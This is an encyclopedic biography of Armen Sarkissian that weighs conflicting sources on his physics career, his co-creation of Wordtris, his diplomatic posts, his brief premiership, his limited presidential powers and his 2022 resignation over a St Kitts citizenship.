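# Armen Sarkissian: physicist, President of Armenia and commentator on technology

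## What did Sarkissian do as a physicist and programmer before 1991?

Armen Sarkissian, born in Yerevan on 23 June 1953, is an Armenian physicist, diplomat, businessman and politician. He was prime minister of Armenia from November 1996 to March 1997 and president from April 2018 until he resigned in January 2022, and he served three terms as ambassador in London. Before holding these offices, he spent about fifteen years in theoretical physics, mostly at Yerevan State University, and helped write Wordtris, a 1991 computer game in which the player builds words from falling letters. This outline of his career comes from the Office of the President of Armenia's official biography, *The fourth President of the Republic of Armenia*. Most accounts of his early life rely on either that office or interviews with him, and they disagree surprisingly often. He is not related to his predecessor as president,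 Serzh Sargsyan, though their surnames are the same in Armenian.

For the first 38 years of Sarkissian's life, Armenia was the smallest of the fifteen Soviet republics by area. Its citizens needed state permission to go abroad, and the KGB, the security police, watched their contacts with foreigners. In 1988 a mass movement in Armenia demanded the transfer of Nagorno-Karabakh, a mostly Armenian region inside neighbouring Soviet Azerbaijan, and the dispute turned into a war. An earthquake in December 1988 killed tens of thousands of people in northern Armenia. Armenians voted for independence in September 1991, three months before the Soviet Union dissolved.

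### Relativity research in Yerevan

Sarkissian graduated from the university's physics department in 1976 and finished his postgraduate studies there in 1978. His office lists the resulting degree as "Doctor of Science", but *Armen Sarkissian* (2022), a profile by the Ukrainian news outlet 112.ua, describes him as a candidate of physical and mathematical sciences. In the Soviet system, the candidate's degree was roughly equivalent to a PhD, and the doctorate was a second, higher degree that scientists usually reached in mid-career, if at all. The candidate's degree is much more likely, since Sarkissian was 25 and only two years out of his first degree.

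One of his student awards has also been overstated. *Duty and Destiny*, a December 2025 profile from the Armenian General Benevolent Union (AGBU), a diaspora charity on whose board he has sat, says he earned Lenin stipends, which were scholarships for outstanding students. *The moment you stop learning, you die* (2019), a Financial Times interview republished by the Office of the President of Armenia, describes him as "winning the prestigious Lenin prize", one of the highest honours in the Soviet Union. His official biography does not list that prize among his awards, so the stipends are almost certainly right.

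Sarkissian's office described him as a former theorist in relativistic astrophysics when he addressed astronomers in Yerevan (Office of the President of Armenia, *President Armen Sarkissian was present at the International Astronomy Conference*, 2019). An A. V. Sarkissian published at least nine journal papers from 1978 to 1987, counting those cited in the later ones. The initials (the future president's patronymic is Vardani), university and subject all match, which is strong evidence that he wrote them, but this is still an inference.

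At least five of the nine papers deal with the bimetric theory of gravitation, which Nathan Rosen, a physicist in Israel and a former collaborator of Albert Einstein, proposed in 1973. In Einstein's general relativity, one mathematical object, the metric, gives the distances and times between neighbouring events, and its curvature is what we experience as gravity. Rosen used two metrics, one for flat space-time, as if there were no matter in it, and one for gravity. The two theories are hard to tell apart where gravity is weak, as in the solar system, but their predictions differ for very dense stars. The Yerevan physicists spent years calculating what such stars would look like if Rosen were right.

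In *Configurations of degenerate masses in the bimetric theory of gravitation*, Saakyan, Sarkisyan and colleagues (1979) calculated how heavy a dense star can become before it collapses. Such stars, including white dwarfs and neutron stars, contain degenerate matter, which is packed so tightly that quantum effects rather than heat hold it up against its own weight. Under Rosen's equations, the maximum was 16.28 times the mass of the Sun. This was 10.5 times the maximum under Einstein's equations, which must therefore have been about 1.55 solar masses. The star also stayed stable at central densities a thousand times greater. Astronomers usually take a dark, compact object of ten solar masses to be a black hole because no neutron star could be so heavy under Einstein's theory, but under Rosen's it could still be a star.

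Chubarian and Sarkissian (1984), in *Slowly rotating superdense configurations in Rosen's bimetric theory of gravitation*, then modeled the stars as rotating. They derived equations for a rotating star's gravitational field, keeping only the effects proportional to the speed of rotation, and solved them exactly outside the star and numerically inside it. From this they calculated the stars' moments of inertia, which measure how hard a body is to spin up or slow down. They also reported that the equations two other physicists had published for the same problem in 1979 were wrong.

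Sarkissian was first author of *On the singularity in Rosen's bimetric theory of gravitation* (1985), in which he, Avakian and Karapetian showed that the theory has a singularity of the Schwarzschild type, a radius at which the solution for the field around a mass breaks down. In Einstein's theory that radius marks the edge of a black hole. They also found that a star is stable only while a quantity they called the secondary mass rises with the density at the star's centre.

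This is solid specialist work by a small group on a theory that never replaced Einstein's. It does not support the description "world-renowned theoretical physicist", which his publisher, Hurst, uses in *Armen Sarkissian*.

### Rosen's letters and the way to Cambridge

Sarkissian told AGBU that KGB officers questioned him about letters from Rosen: "They thought these were spy letters, but they were just physics papers." His account is the only evidence of the interrogation. The correspondence is easy to believe, since he was publishing on Rosen's theory. Letters from Israel would have drawn attention because Moscow had broken off relations with the country in 1967.

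He also says his work on gravitation won him a patron, a "Professor Lagunov, Rector of Moscow State University", who invited him to Moscow. This must be Anatoly Logunov, the theoretical physicist who was the university's rector from 1977 to 1992. An unstressed *o* sounds like an *a* in Russian, which would explain the spelling. Logunov had a professional reason to be interested, because he was developing a rival to general relativity. *The relativistic theory of gravitation and its consequences* (Logunov, Loskutov and Mestvirishvili, 1988) argues that Einstein's theory forces physicists to give up fundamental principles, and offers a replacement.

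By Sarkissian's account, the Soviet government refused six times to let him travel. In 1984 Martin Rees, the Cambridge astrophysicist who later became Astronomer Royal and president of the Royal Society, invited him, and the government let him go after his mentors gave personal guarantees. His family stayed behind, "kept as hostages" in his words. *Armenian President Nominates a Successor*, a January 2018 analysis in Eurasia Daily Monitor, argues more sceptically that the authorities and state security must have trusted him to give him permission at all. The two accounts are compatible, since guarantees from someone like a Moscow rector were one way a Soviet scientist became trusted.

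At Cambridge, Sarkissian worked at the Institute of Astronomy and, by his account, became friends with Stephen Hawking. He also says he challenged the conclusions of Hannes Alfvén, the Nobel laureate who founded much of plasma physics, at a seminar Alfvén gave. Sarkissian thought such a challenge was risky in the Soviet scientific hierarchy, but Alfvén took him to lunch.

His rank there and his rank at home are harder to establish. Three career summaries cover the same years: the official biography, the 112.ua profile, and a foreign ministry CV that the state news agency, Armenpress, printed in *Armen Sarkissian elected 4th President of Armenia*.

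| Source | Post in Yerevan | Post at Cambridge | Computer modelling department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the President of Armenia | Professor of physics, 1976–90 | Visiting researcher, later professor, 1984–85 | Founded it at some point in 1976–90 |
| Armenpress (foreign ministry CV) | Professor of physics, 1976–84 | Visiting research fellow, later professor, 1984–85 and 1989–91, in one entry with London University | Founder, entered under 1976–84 |
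| 112.ua | Assistant, 1979–84; taught theoretical physics, 1985–92 | Visiting lecturer, 1984–85 | Headed it, 1990–92 |

A professorship from 1976 cannot be right, because the same official biography lists him as a postgraduate student until 1978. The assistant's post in the 112.ua profile fits the usual course of a Soviet career. Descriptions of his Cambridge post also vary. Eurasia Daily Monitor calls him a "visiting professor", while the columnist Harut Sassounian, who has known him for decades, says he was a Cambridge professor from 1982, two years before anyone else places him in the country. Sarkissian himself told AGBU he was a "visiting researcher", which is the safest description, because a professor at Cambridge in the 1980s held a chair and a visitor of a year or so would not have.

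The sources are even less clear about the London post. The foreign ministry CV calls the institution the "Institute of Mathematics of London University", and JAMnews' *Armenia's ruling party nominates its presidential candidate* calls it the "London School of Mathematics". Both names probably refer to the School of Mathematical Sciences at Queen Mary and Westfield College, a part of London University, where the CV lists him as an honorary senior research fellow.

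After his year in Cambridge, he went back to Rosen's theory. *On a problem in the bimetric theory of gravitation* (Avakyan, Sarkissian and Chubaryan, 1987) found that a single numerical integration serves for all stars whose pressure is proportional to their density, whatever the constant of proportionality or the pressure at the centre. *Accretion disks in the bimetric theory of gravitation* (Chubarian, Paul and Sarkissian, 1987) covered the discs of gas that spiral into compact objects, and the strong gravity at a disc's inner edge.

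By then he was also moving into computing. At Yerevan State University he set up a department for the computer modelling of complex systems, which uses equations or rules to imitate a system's behaviour. Some online biographies give its founding date as 1988, the most believable of the published dates. That date fits with his heading the department from 1990 to 1992, and with his recollection that the work on simulating power stations followed the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. The foreign ministry's dates of 1976–84 look like a layout error that attached the department to the entry for his first university job.

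Sarkissian's research ended when he moved to London in 1991 to open Armenia's embassy, although he had hoped to continue it alongside diplomacy. "Being a research physicist is like being a concert pianist," he told the Financial Times, explaining that the skill is lost without daily practice.

### Wordtris

In Tetris, which Alexey Pajitnov wrote at a Moscow computing centre in 1984, the player fits falling shapes into complete rows. Wordtris uses falling letters instead. *Falling Into Entertainment*, a November 1991 article in the Los Angeles Times, describes the blocks drifting down into a well half full of water, where each block floats on open water or pushes down the block it lands on. Once a column reaches the bottom of the well, further blocks pile up above the surface. Holzberg's 1992 review *WordTris*, in the magazine Compute!, adds that words of three or more letters count across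 or down, at any depth, and that rare letters such as Z and Q score more. The game ends when a block reaches the top.

Suppose a game of Wordtris has a C floating in the first column, an X in the second and a T in the third, and the next block is an A. If the player drops the A on the X, the X sinks one row and the A takes its place, spelling CAT. The word scores and its three letters vanish, leaving the X in the well. To spell CAT downwards in a single column, the player has to drop the T first, then the A, then the C, because each new block pushes the earlier ones deeper. The game also displays a "magic word" as a target. If it were CAT, completing it would earn a bonus and empty the whole well, including the X. Other blocks work as wild cards or erasers. Deseret News' *Wordtris an educational Tetris* (1992) notes that at expert level on the console versions a word needs four letters, so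 CAT would not score.

In February 2018, as a candidate for president, Sarkissian told reporters how the game Wordtris originated (Armenpress, *Potential presidential candidate Armen Sarkissian presents story behind creating TETRIS-WORDTRIS*). He said that he and his colleagues had designed a model for simulating systems in real time, such as a thermal or nuclear power station. Operators had learned their job on the real plant before Chernobyl, he said, but afterwards there was a demand for them to learn it on a computer. According to him, the model also proved useful in biology, social science and machine translation, and the game began as a simplified form of it. A photograph in the AGBU profile shows him at his desk in Yerevan in the 1980s with an IBM PC XT, on which, according to the caption, he perfected Wordtris.

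Experience with real-time simulation would certainly help someone program a game that has to respond instantly to a player, but it explains less about the design of Wordtris. The game was the fourth in a Soviet-made series, after Tetris, Welltris and Faces, and its new element was spelling.

The published credits establish Sarkissian's part in *Wordtris* fairly well. For the 1992 Super Nintendo version, MobyGames' *Wordtris* credits Sergei Utkin, Vjacheslav Tsoy and Armen V. Sarkissian with both the original design and the original programming. Sarkissian's own list in 2018 included a fourth person, Ara Shahazyan. The games history *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 8* attributes the design to two of Pajitnov's Russian partners, whom it leaves unnamed, at Dialog, a small company he formed with friends once Soviet law allowed private companies. The two may well be Utkin and Tsoy, with Sarkissian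 in Yerevan, but that is a guess.

Dialog would also explain how the game got to America. Spectrum HoloByte, a Californian publisher, had already brought out Tetris and then bought Welltris from Pajitnov, so there was already a route for another game of the kind. Sarkissian wrote about the sale to Spectrum HoloByte in The Hollywood Reporter in March 2023, but five years earlier he had told the Armenian reporters that "IBM and Nintendo bought this game from us". Evidence from the time goes against the earlier statement. Spectrum HoloByte's name is on the game in the 1991 review, which gives the required machine as "IBM and compatibles", and on the box of the 1992 PC release, as catalogued in Eli's Software Encyclopedia's *Wordtris*. The same company launched the versions for Nintendo's consoles. IBM and Nintendo made machines that ran Wordtris, but nothing in these sources shows that either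 company bought it.

Sarkissian also said that the copyright belonged to Armenika, a company registered in Delaware that "once had successes from the US up to Korea". FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Former Armenian President Armen Sarkissian says nations must adapt*, an interview from after his presidency, also mentions a company he registered in the United States. Soviet programmers with an American publisher could plausibly have used a Delaware company, but both statements come from Sarkissian himself, and the company's ownership and earnings remain unconfirmed.

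The sales claims are the weakest part of the story. FOX 11 reported that Wordtris "and related versions" sold hundreds of millions of copies. Thought Economics, introducing an interview with Pajitnov and the brand's owners, puts sales of all versions of Tetris at over 520 million. Wordtris was a spin-off released on DOS, the Macintosh and two Nintendo consoles, and even 200 million copies would be nearly two-fifths of that total. The computer magazine START (1990) called the original Tetris a spectacular hit in America when it had sold "well over 100,000 copies" there. The FOX 11 figure can only make sense if "related versions" includes Tetris itself, which Sarkissian did not create.

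Tetris Gold causes the same confusion. It was a later compilation of Wordtris and Tetris, and Sarkissian told AGBU that it was the number one game for five or six years. *Armen Sarkissian*, his Milken Institute speaker biography, ranks "Tetris Gold-Wordtris" first in the world in the early 1990s, and Hurst Publishers shortens his role to "co-creator of TETRIS-Gold". None of the three sources provides a chart or a sales figure. Reviewers did like Wordtris. Holzberg called it "a terrific computer game", and the Los Angeles Times gave it three stars out of five. *A Tale of the Mirror World* credits it with pioneering the word-construction games that came later.

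## How did he become ambassador and prime minister, and what did he do between offices?

In October 1991, weeks after Armenians voted for independence, President Levon Ter-Petrosyan asked Sarkissian to open an embassy in London. The date comes from the career summary in Armenpress' 2013 news report *Armen Sargsyan appointed Armenian Ambassador to UK*. Most of the rest is Sarkissian's own account. He told AGBU that he knew Ter-Petrosyan from the Matenadaran, Yerevan's library of old manuscripts, and that he accepted reluctantly, as "a zero diplomat with zero experience in politics". The choice made some sense because Armenia had few diplomats, as Moscow had run foreign policy for all the Soviet republics. Sarkissian had also worked in Cambridge, and while abroad in the late 1980s he had helped journalists and researchers travel to Armenia.

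He went back to London with a paper signed by Ter-Petrosyan. Foreign Office staff were shocked, he says, because nobody from a former Soviet republic had made such a request before. They also had a legal reason to hesitate, since Britain did not yet recognise Armenia. *Armenia and United Kingdom mark 30th anniversary of establishment of diplomatic relations* (Embassy of Armenia to the United Kingdom, 2022) dates British recognition to 31 December 1991 and diplomatic relations to 20 January 1992. The embassy, Armenia's first in Europe, opened later in 1992.

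The Armenian government could not pay for its London embassy. By Sarkissian's account, London's Armenian community provided Armenia House, near the church of St Sarkis in Kensington, for one pound a year and covered all the expenses. According to *£17.4 Million*, a 2023 report by the Armenian investigative news outlet Hetq, the embassy had two rooms in the house and was still in them three decades later. By then it paid rent (£21,000 for 2023–24), and the government was buying a building of its own. Sarkissian had to find rich and well-connected friends for the embassy, and he was good at it. In *Kocharian Spokesman Named Armenia's New Envoy In Britain*, Danielyan names Vache Manukian, a millionaire businessman based in Britain, as one of the main donors.

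Mediamax's *57 Members of Both Houses of the British Parliament Appealed* (2000) credits Sarkissian with the idea for the British-Armenian All-Party Parliamentary Group, which dates from 1992. In July 2000 the group organised a petition in which 57 MPs and peers asked Tony Blair to recognise the Armenian genocide of 1915.

### Other postings and disputed dates

From London, Sarkissian also served as Armenia's ambassador to Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, the Vatican and the European Union. The EastWest Institute, a New York think tank on whose board he sat, also lists him as ambassador to NATO. New states with few diplomats often accredit one person to several capitals. He also held the title of Senior Ambassador to Europe, with the rank of deputy foreign minister. Jamestown Foundation's *Armenian Prime Minister Replaced*, published in November 1996, describes this job as coordinating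 Armenia's envoys across the continent, which he had done since 1993.

He held the London post three times. Biographies disagree about when, but news reports from the time settle most of it.

| London term | Best-supported dates | Other dates in circulation |
|---|---|---|
| First | Sent in late 1991, ambassador from 1992 to November 1996 | 1992–93; 1991–95 |
| Second | Autumn 1998 to April 2000 | 1998–99 |
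| Third | September 2013 to April 2018 | None |

The dates 1992–93 come from the Government of Armenia's *Armen Sargsyan*, a CV on its page of former prime ministers. The CV probably ends the London term too early, because it lists his European posts one after another although he held several at once. RFE/RL's *Armenia* (1996), a dispatch from the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, still described him as ambassador to Britain in November 1996. The foreign ministry CV printed by Armenpress ends his first term in 1995 and his second in 1999. Both dates are a year too early. The 1996 dispatch contradicts the first, and two independent reports date his dismissal from the second term to April 2000.

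### Prime minister, November 1996 to March 1997

Ter-Petrosyan won re-election on 22 September 1996 with 51.75% of the vote, just above the 50% he needed to avoid a run-off. Vazgen Manukyan, a former prime minister, came second with 41%. These are the official figures reported by the US Helsinki Commission, which monitors human rights abroad. The US Department of State's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices 1996* (1997) noted "numerous irregularities and serious breaches of the election law". The main opposition parties rejected the result. A mass demonstration followed in Yerevan on 25 September, and there were clashes. The opposition then asked the Constitutional Court to order a new election.

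The court had not yet ruled when Prime Minister Hrant Bagratian resigned on 4 November and Ter-Petrosyan replaced him with Sarkissian. The chairman of the ruling party had blamed Bagratian for the country's economic troubles. But *Armenia* (Hovannisian, 1996), another RFE/RL dispatch, says Bagratian resigned mainly because he could not get control of the "power ministries", which ran the army, the police and the security service.

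The constitution of the time gave the president the power to appoint the prime minister, and RFE/RL reported that Ter-Petrosyan had signed a decree naming Sarkissian his fifth prime minister in five years. Some biographies wrongly say that Sarkissian was "elected", perhaps because parliament approved his programme afterwards.

News reports from that week do not give Ter-Petrosyan's reasons for choosing Sarkissian. The president probably wanted people whom foreign governments and investors would trust after the disputed vote. He also brought home his ambassadors to the United Nations and Canada to be ministers. The new government's priorities included foreign investment and better relations with the Armenian diaspora, which Sarkissian admitted had been "in poor shape" since the election. Sarkissian had also been abroad for five years and belonged to none of the factions around the president.

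That independence left him with little power over his own government. Jamestown Foundation's *Armenian President Inaugurated, Government Installed* reports that President Ter-Petrosyan formed the cabinet of 23, only eight of whom were new. He merged the interior and security ministries and gave the combined ministry to Serzh Sargsyan, who later, as president, sent Sarkissian back to London in 2013. So the ministries that had defeated Bagratian stayed under the control of the president's allies.

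Sarkissian also inherited a draft budget for 1997, which Bagratian had already sent to parliament. It raised spending by about $100 million, to $388 million for central government and a further $20–25 million for local communities. Most of the new money was to come from value added tax. The rate would stay the same, but revenue was supposed to rise by 90% because importers would start paying what they owed. Hovannisian noted that many of the businesses that paid no tax had protectors in high office. Sarkissian could take on those officials, or he could cut welfare, health care, education and the army. He left office before the first quarter of 1997 ended.

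His clearest achievement was abolishing the Ministry of Information, which had controlled news and media activity. Tchilingirian's *Armenia* (1997), a sympathetic assessment written just after Sarkissian resigned, lists this among his first acts. A commission of officials and heads of independent media took over planning the privatisation of the media, including state television. The previous government had already begun taking the press out of state ownership, according to Yerevan Press Club's *Armenian Media in 1996*, so the idea was not entirely his.

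The state also soon resumed the ministry's work. *Uncertain Future for Armenians' Internet Access* (1998), from the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), reports that the government had replaced the ministry with a Chief Directorate for Information and Book Publishing. CPJ considered Armenia's newspapers free but too poor to resist outside pressure, and closing a ministry could not solve that problem. Crediting Sarkissian with bringing press freedom to Armenia is therefore an exaggeration.

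Some biographies also credit him with restructuring the energy sector, but the news reports are about fuel supplies. The United States had promised $30 million for a project to help Armenia import natural gas, due to start in the second half of 1997. According to the Armenian-American newspaper Asbarez, the American ambassador, Peter Tomsen, said it would start in April instead because Sarkissian had insisted. This is the best evidence of a practical result from his premiership, since Tomsen represented the other side of the negotiation.

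Sarkissian held talks in Moscow in December 1996. RFE/RL reported that he announced that a planned gas pipeline from Russia to Turkey should cross Armenia, and that Russia would help reopen the railway through Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia. Russia later laid its pipeline to Turkey under the Black Sea instead.

Sarkissian's programme included administrative reform, but in 1998 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) still listed civil service reform as something the government intended to start.

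He spent nearly two weeks of January 1997 in the United States, where he met Vice President Al Gore, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and World Bank president James Wolfensohn. The Los Angeles Times' *Emigres Called Key to Armenia's Future* reports that he predicted Armenia would achieve both democracy and economic success within ten years. At home, he had opened talks with the opposition, including the Dashnak party, which the authorities had banned more than two years earlier. RFE/RL's *Armenia* (1997) reports that his own government's Justice Ministry refused to register the party again on 8 January, within days of his meeting with its leaders.

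Sarkissian had surgery on his trachea in London in February and resigned on 6 March because of an illness he has since said was cancer. Opposition politicians suspected a quarrel with the president, which he denied, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Armenian Prime Minister Resigns, Medical Reasons Questioned*. On 20 March Ter-Petrosyan named Robert Kocharian, the leader of Nagorno-Karabakh, to succeed Sarkissian.

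Sarkissian's term lasted 136 days, and he was fit to work for only about three months of it. In that time he closed a ministry, started talks and sped up an aid project, but tax collection and policing needed more time and power than he had. Tchilingirian also credits him with restoring public confidence in the government, but cites no poll or other measure. The opposition's praise for his efforts at reconciliation is better evidence, because its leaders had no reason to flatter a man Ter-Petrosyan had appointed.

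### Back to London, and out again

After his recovery, Sarkissian spent about a year as an adviser to the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which finances the move to market economies in former communist countries. He returned to the London embassy in late 1998. Kocharian was president by then, and he dismissed Sarkissian in April 2000.

Foreign ministry sources attributed the dismissal to a new four-year limit on ambassadors' terms. Sarkissian had been back for only eighteen months, though his two terms together came to about six years. Armenian News Network / Groong's *President Kocharian dismisses senior ambassador in continuing power consolidation* (2000) argues that Kocharian was removing a possible rival. Groong openly sided with Sarkissian, and also notes that he had said he was not seeking the presidency. Danielyan, who was more detached, likewise links the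 dismissal to the power struggle that followed the October 1999 shootings in parliament, in which gunmen killed the prime minister and the speaker. The political explanation is more convincing than the official one, because a successor would normally have been ready for a routine rotation, but Kocharian left the post empty until early 2001.

### Banker, academic and adviser

Armenpress's 2013 summary lists Sarkissian as special adviser to the EBRD's president and, in 1999–2000, "a Governor of EBRD". Every member country names one governor, usually a minister, to a board that meets about once a year, so he would have represented Armenia rather than run the bank. Sources also disagree on the dates of these roles. The foreign ministry CV puts both in 1993–2000, while the Office of the President of Armenia lists them under 2000–2013. Groong's account, from April 2000, fits the rest of his career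 best. It places the advisory job between his illness and his return to the embassy.

At Cambridge, where he had worked on gravitation theory in the 1980s, he founded what became the Eurasia Centre at the Judge Business School. It began as a research programme in 1999 or 2000, and he directed the centre from 2001 to 2011, according to the foreign ministry CV. His subject was how former Soviet countries build state institutions and move to free markets. AGBU says the centre educated hundreds of young people, many of them Armenian. At the same time he ran Eurasia House International in London, which brought together politicians and business leaders from the West and the former Soviet Union at conferences.

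He also chaired the World Economic Forum's council on energy security. The forum's councils brought together outside experts on a subject but had no power to make decisions. He led the energy work of the Euro-Atlantic Security Initiative, and by 2013 he was vice-chairman of the EastWest Institute's board.

His paid work was mostly for large companies. Armenpress lists him as senior adviser to the chairman of BP and as adviser to the chairman and board of Alcatel, the French telecoms company. He also advised Bekaert, a Belgian steel company, chaired Cambridge Pharmaceuticals and sat on the board of the Belgian company Rosy Blue. The presidential biography also lists Telefónica and Bank of America Merrill Lynch. In March 2013 he joined the board of Lydian International, which owned the Amulsar gold mine project in Armenia, according to Epress.am's *Former Armenian PM Who Welcomed Prince Charles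 to Armenia Now Ambassador*.

None of these biographies names a project he worked on or a decision he influenced. Hurst, his publisher, describes the advisory jobs as "senior positions" at BP, Alcatel-Lucent and Bank of America, which makes him sound like an executive. The companies probably wanted political advice and introductions in the former Soviet Union, where a former prime minister could get meetings that their own managers could not.

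### The network as an asset

President Serzh Sargsyan sent Sarkissian back to London as ambassador by a decree of 27 September 2013. According to AGBU, Sarkissian took no salary and paid for his own living costs and the embassy's renovation. Armenpress' *Armenia's Ambassador to UK hands credentials over to Queen Elizabeth II* reports that he presented his credentials to the Queen on 5 March, apparently in 2014, but AGBU dates its photograph of the ceremony to October 2013. He was also ambassador to Ireland. Armenpress' *President Sargsyan signs decree on relieving Armen Sarkissian from post of Ambassador* dates the end of both postings to 5 April 2018, four days before Sarkissian became president.

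By 2018 Sarkissian had been Armenia's ambassador in London for a total of about eleven years, and had spent most of the time between postings among executives, bankers and conference organisers. His supporters later presented these contacts as the main thing he brought to the presidency. The office had few powers, so a president had to rely on personal access to get things done abroad. AGBU quotes a foreign ambassador, first interviewed by The Spectator, who said nearly every world leader would agree to see Sarkissian and called this "a huge asset" for so small a country.

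Sarkissian's contacts were real, but their economic value is harder to show. In May 2013 the Prince of Wales visited Armenia with the help of Yerevan, My Love, a charity Sarkissian had founded. In 2000 Groong credited his embassy with making Britain the largest foreign investor in Armenia and its third-largest trading partner. But in 2020, a pandemic year, trade between the two countries came to $64.5 million, and the Embassy of Armenia to the United Kingdom described the volumes as "not high".

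## What could he do as president, and why did he resign?

Sarkissian took office on 9 April 2018, the day Armenia completed its change to a parliamentary system, which voters had approved in a December 2015 referendum. Unlike his three predecessors, he was chosen by parliament instead of by popular vote and could not veto bills. Massis Post (2018) called the new presidency "a figurehead position".

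### The powers of the office

Under Articles 124 and 125 of Armenia's constitution (available in English on ARLIS, the country's official legal database), parliament elects the president for seven years, and nobody can serve twice. Article 129 gives the president 21 days to sign a law that parliament has passed or ask the Constitutional Court whether it is constitutional. If the court approves the law, he has five days to sign. If he does nothing, the speaker of parliament signs in his place. So the president can delay a law he considers constitutional but foolish for less than four weeks.

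The president makes most appointments and dismissals under Article 139, on the proposal of the prime minister or another body. He has three days to send a proposal back with his objections. If the proposer insists, he must sign or go to the Constitutional Court. If he does neither, the decision takes effect without his signature.

The government and parliament control almost everything else. The armed forces answer to the government, and the prime minister chairs the Security Council and becomes commander-in-chief in wartime. The president recommends three of the Constitutional Court's nine judges, but each needs the votes of three-fifths of parliament.

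### The vote of 2 March 2018

President Serzh Sargsyan, who was near the end of his second term, nominated Sarkissian in January 2018. RFE/RL reported that opposition leaders suspected Sargsyan meant to stay in power as prime minister. A president with no party of his own would have suited that plan.

According to The Armenian Mirror-Spectator (2018), the ruling Republican Party, its Dashnak coalition partners and businessman Gagik Tsarukian's alliance backed Sarkissian. Yelk, an opposition alliance with nine seats whose leaders included Nikol Pashinyan, rejected him and questioned whether he was eligible.

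Sarkissian, the only candidate, won a secret ballot by 90 votes to 10. He needed 79 votes, three-quarters of the 105 seats, to win in the first round. Armenpress reported one further ballot as invalid, while RFE/RL counted it as an abstention. At least one of the votes against him must have come from outside Yelk.

### The Velvet Revolution

As the opposition had guessed, parliament elected Serzh Sargsyan prime minister on 17 April, and the protests that Pashinyan was already leading grew quickly. On 21 April Sarkissian walked into the crowd on Yerevan's Republic Square without a security escort and urged Pashinyan to negotiate. Pashinyan and Sargsyan met in front of television cameras the next morning. Sargsyan walked out after a few minutes, and police detained Pashinyan later that day. On 23 April they released him, and Sargsyan resigned. Parliament elected Pashinyan prime minister on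 8 May.

In an admiring profile, the British magazine The Spectator wrote that "it was Sarkissian's intervention that kept the peace." His admirers also say that he threatened to resign if anyone used violence.

It is fair to say that Sarkissian helped to calm things down at some personal risk, but the sequence of events does not support a stronger claim. The talks he had urged collapsed almost at once, and the arrests came after his walk. Pashinyan had told his followers from the start not to fight the police. On the last day unarmed soldiers in uniform joined the march, and Sargsyan chose to resign rather than use force. Sarkissian had no authority over the army or the police, so he could not have ordered them to hold back. A private threat to resign might have carried some weight, since losing a president within two weeks would have badly embarrassed Sargsyan, but the report of that threat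 comes from Sarkissian's side.

In June 2018, when Pashinyan was prime minister, Sarkissian said publicly that the constitution lacked balance and that the president needed more power relative to the prime minister. He repeated the point for the rest of his term.

### The war of 2020

Azerbaijan attacked Nagorno-Karabakh on 27 September 2020 and won the war in 44 days. Sarkissian gave interviews to foreign broadcasters and visited France and Italy to ask for support. His contacts abroad suited him to this work, but he had no part in running the war. Pashinyan agreed the ceasefire of 9–10 November with the presidents of Russia and Azerbaijan, and Sarkissian said he learned of it from the press.

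The agreement gave up a great deal of territory, and crowds in Yerevan demanded that Pashinyan resign. In an address on 16 November, Sarkissian called early elections essential and proposed an interim "National Accord Government" to prepare them. He could only propose this, because the president formally calls elections only after parliament has been dissolved, and the constitution allows dissolution only when parliament fails to elect a prime minister or approve the government's programme. Early elections were held seven months later, in June 2021. Pashinyan stayed in charge until the vote, and his party won.

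In January 2021 Sarkissian published an article calling for a "Fourth Republic", a fresh start after the republic of 1918–20, Soviet Armenia and the state founded in 1991.

### The general he would not dismiss

On 25 February 2021 the army's General Staff issued a statement demanding that Pashinyan and his government resign. Pashinyan called this an attempted coup and asked the president to dismiss the chief of the General Staff, Onik Gasparyan. Under Article 139, the dispute went as follows:

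| Date in 2021 | What happened | Effect under the constitution |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Pashinyan proposed the dismissal | Sarkissian had three days to object |
| 27 February | Sarkissian returned the decree with objections, and Pashinyan sent it again | Sarkissian had to sign or go to the Constitutional Court |
| 2 March | Sarkissian refused to sign, and said he would ask the court to review the law on military service | He had not challenged the decree itself |
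| 10 March | Pashinyan's office announced that Gasparyan was out | The dismissal took effect without a signature |

Gasparyan called his removal unconstitutional and went to court over it.

The outcome was partly Sarkissian's own choice, although people often cite this episode as proof that the president was powerless. He could have sent the decree itself to the Constitutional Court, which would at least have delayed the dismissal. But that would have meant siding with generals who had just told an elected government to go, and signing the decree would have meant siding with Pashinyan. He avoided both by challenging a related law instead, which also meant that Pashinyan got the dismissal he wanted.

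### The resignation

Sarkissian announced his resignation on 23 January 2022, while he was abroad and a little over three years before the end of his term. He said the president lacked "the necessary tools to influence the fundamental processes in domestic and foreign policy". He complained that he could not influence questions of war and peace or veto bills he thought harmful, and he also complained of attacks on himself and his family. In his resignation message, he said the presidency "should not be the object of gossip and conspiracy theories", according to IMI Daily's *Armenian President Resigns Upon Discovery He Was Saint Kitts & Nevis Citizen*.

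He described the limits of the office accurately, and the 2020 war is a good example of them. But he knew about these limits when he accepted the job.

The next day Hetq argued instead, in *The Pyramid of Lies Collapsed*, that he had resigned only because he had been a citizen of St Kitts and Nevis, a small Caribbean state, before he became president. Article 124 requires anyone becoming president to have held "citizenship of only the Republic of Armenia" for the preceding six years. For Sarkissian that period ran from March 2012 to March 2018.

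### The letters about St Kitts

Hetq was working with the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), an international network of investigative journalists. OCCRP was looking into the St Kitts programme that grants citizenship to foreigners who invest there. The letters exchanged with Sarkissian, which Hetq (2022) published, show the order of events.

| Date in January 2022 | Event |
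|---|---|
| 11 | OCCRP asks Sarkissian about a St Kitts passport bought "in or about 2009" and renewed in about 2019 |
| 17 | His office answers that he does not believe these assertions are accurate, and asks for evidence. OCCRP says it has seen the passport |
| 20 | Sarkissian confirms that he invested in St Kitts and received citizenship, but says he gave it up |
| 21 | OCCRP asks for dates and documents by 24 January |
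| 23 | Sarkissian declines to send documents, and announces his resignation the same day |
| 24 | Hetq publishes its first report |

The reports came out after Sarkissian resigned, a point stressed in some accounts favourable to him, but he had known for twelve days that they were coming. In the week before he resigned, his office had announced that he was taking a short holiday for medical tests after a visit to the United Arab Emirates, as Dovich reported for the Armenian news site CivilNet.

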